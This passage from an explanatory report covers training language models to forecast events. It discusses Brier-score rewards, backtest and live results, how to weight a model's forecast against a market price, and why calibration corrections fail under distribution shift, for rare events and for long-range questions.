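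Chandak and colleagues found that rewarding only correct guesses hurt calibration, as in the earlier experiments with right-or-wrong rewards. Using the Brier score alone made the model explore less on hard questions, probably because the score rises so little when the model improves on them. If the model's stated confidence q equals its chance c of being right, its expected score is c², so improving that chance from 5% to 10% raises the score by only 0.0075. With an extra point for a correct guess, the increase is 0.0575.

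Even under a proper scoring rule, a model that exaggerates its confidence scores higher whenever its guess turns out right, so training needs many outcomes before honest confidence scores better overall. Chandak and colleagues avoided yes-or-no questions because these add more luck, since bad reasoning still gives the right answer half the time.

### How much training has helped

Chandak and colleagues report that training improved both accuracy and calibration on questions from May to August 2025, and that their model matched much larger commercial models. According to the project's blog post, *OpenForecaster*, the model was much more accurate than models over twelve times its size on 86 questions from another benchmark. Both tests are backtests, but careful ones, because the news archive was fixed and the test events came after the underlying model's release. Calibration also improved on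 general science and fact questions, so the model seems to have learned something about its own uncertainty that applies beyond news.

*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) had earlier reported a similar result. A model with 14 billion parameters, trained on prediction-market questions, matched or beat OpenAI's much larger o1 in accuracy and was much better calibrated.

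Training has also helped larger models. *Training LLMs to Predict World Events*, Mantic's guest post for Thinking Machines, describes training models specifically for forecasting. It uses a scale on which 0 reflects no knowledge and 100 is a perfect score. In a backtest on Metaculus questions from spring 2025, training raised the open model gpt-oss-120b from 38.6 to 45.8, about level with Gemini 3 Pro. If all the questions had been yes-or-no, the model would typically have given 69% to what actually happened, up from 65%.

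In a more recent experiment, Ye and colleagues trained a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters to imitate the research and forecasts of a larger model, without rewarding it for outcomes. On 230 later events, also in a backtest, its accuracy rose from 34.8% to 42.8% and its Brier score improved from 0.924 to 0.749 (on the scale from 0 to 2). Giving every outcome an equal chance would have scored 0.771, so the model did far worse than that before the training and only slightly better afterward. The trained model also used its tools 3.7 times per forecast instead of 1.4, so some of the gain may come from more research rather than better judgment.

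Results on live questions are rarer and less impressive. Foresight-32B, a model trained on outcomes, had a better Brier score on old Metaculus questions it had not trained on (0.179) than a much larger model with ordinary prompting (0.211). But Murphy compared its live ForecastBench entry from November 2025 with a baseline that used only market prices and base rates, with no language model. Foresight did worse by 1.5 points on the 100-point scale, a difference small enough to be luck.

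### Adding a model's forecast to a market price

A model that forecasts worse than the market can still improve on the market price, if it tends to disagree in the right direction. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, work out when this happens. Let g be the market's forecast, f the model's and y the outcome, and combine the two as

combined forecast = g + w × (f − g)

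where w is the weight on the model. The best weight and the resulting improvement in the Brier score are

w = −E[(f − g)(g − y)] / E[(f − g)²]

improvement = (E[(f − g)(g − y)])² / E[(f − g)²]

where E means the average over many questions. If the model's disagreement with the market is unrelated to the market's errors, the top of each fraction is zero and the model adds nothing, however accurate or confident it is.

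Suppose the market gives a 70% chance to every event in a large set, when half of them actually have an 80% chance and half have a 60% chance. The model distinguishes the two groups but exaggerates the difference, giving 95% and 45%. Its expected Brier score is 0.2225, worse than the market's 0.21. The best weighted average of the two forecasts gives the model a weight of 0.4 and the market 0.6. This produces forecasts of exactly 80% and 60% and lowers the expected score to 0.20.

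Tiwari and colleagues tested this on 4,974 resolved questions with four open models, which saw neither the market's forecast nor any news. The best model on its own had a Brier score 25% worse than the recalibrated forecasts from markets, crowds and statistical models. Combining all four models with those forecasts, using weights fitted only to questions that had already resolved, improved the score by 3.35%, from 0.0757 to 0.0732.

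The gain was too small to distinguish from zero on Polymarket, where traders bet real money, and roughly ten times as large on Manifold, which uses play money. Across the markets and crowds, the models' average weight fell from 0.20 in the quarter of questions with the least participation to 0.03 in the quarter with the most, probably because larger crowds have already found most of what a model can add.

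Showing a model the existing forecast before it answered roughly halved the benefit of combining the two forecasts. A model that has seen the market price tends to repeat it, as GPT-4.5 did on ForecastBench, so its answer adds less independent information. Developers who want to combine forecasts should therefore get the model's answer before bringing in the market price.

The evidence is not yet conclusive. On 1,173 later questions that Tiwari and colleagues set aside, the gain was nearly as large (0.0023) but could have been due to chance. All the forecasts were backtests, and stronger models with search might add more. In Alur and colleagues' backtest on 322 heavily traded markets, their system scored 0.126 and the market 0.111, but a mix with a third of the weight on the system beat both, scoring 0.106. On 76 easier market questions from ForecastBench, mixing the price into the system's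 forecast made it slightly worse, which is unsurprising because the system had already seen the price.

### Where past outcomes stop helping

Corrections are fitted to past outcomes, so they fail when the past record no longer applies. The forecaster in the central-bank example was perfectly calibrated under the old policy, giving an 80% chance of a rate rise when inflation was high. Platt scaling fitted to that period would give a = 1 and b = 0, so it would leave the 80% forecast unchanged even after the new governor had cut the true chance to 30%. Any kind of distribution shift can cause this failure.

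The system can change too. If a developer replaces a model whose forecasts were too close to 50% with a well-calibrated one but keeps a = 1.73, events with an 85% chance will get forecasts of 95%, which adds 0.01 to the expected Brier score. A leaky backtest creates the same problem by making the system's forecasts look more cautious than they are. Alur and colleagues' live test doesn't show whether their correction helps on new questions, because they did not report the system's score without it.

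Using one correction for all questions can also miss errors that cancel out. A system might be overconfident about politics and equally overcautious about finance, and a rule fitted to both would correct neither. Separate rules would help, but each would be fitted to fewer outcomes. Tiwari and colleagues therefore mix the weights fitted to one source with the overall weights. The source's own weights get a share of n / (n + 50), where n is the number of its resolved questions, so the share is 17% with ten outcomes and 80% with 200. This keeps the system from overreacting to a few results, but it also makes it slow to adjust when a source becomes less reliable.

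Rare events provide especially little data for correcting confidence. If a system gives a 1% chance to each of a hundred independent events and none happens, the true rate could still be 3%, because even at that rate there is a 5% chance of seeing no events. Platt scaling gets around this shortage only by assuming that one formula fits the whole range, so the many forecasts near the middle determine the corrections at the extremes. With a = 1.73, it turns 99% into 99.97%, which implies that such forecasts fail about once in 2,900 times, a rate too low to check with a test of 498 questions.

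Long-range questions do have outcomes, but they come too late. A developer who wants to correct ten-year forecasts has to wait ten years, and by then the model that made them will be long out of use. Chandak and colleagues considered even ordinary live questions too slow for training, so they used past news. Training only on long-range questions that have already resolved would repeat the selection problem in CUSP's dates and teach a model to expect events too soon.

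A correction fitted to one-month forecasts may not work for ten-year ones. A system may hedge too much about next month, when most things stay as they are, and too little about a decade from now, when its assumptions may no longer hold. Moving its probabilities closer to 0% or 100% would then improve the short-range forecasts but make the long-range ones worse.

Even without outcomes, researchers can check whether long-range forecasts contradict each other. For example, the chance that two events both happen can't exceed the chance of either. *OpenForecaster* reports that training reduced contradictions overall in forecasts for 2025 to 2028, by 15% on one measure and 4% on another. Contradictions about two events both happening fell by 75% on the first measure, but contradictions between the chances of an event happening and not happening rose by 46%. Forecasts that don't contradict each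 other can still be wrong. A model might give an event a 90% chance of happening and a 10% chance of not happening when its true chance is 50%.
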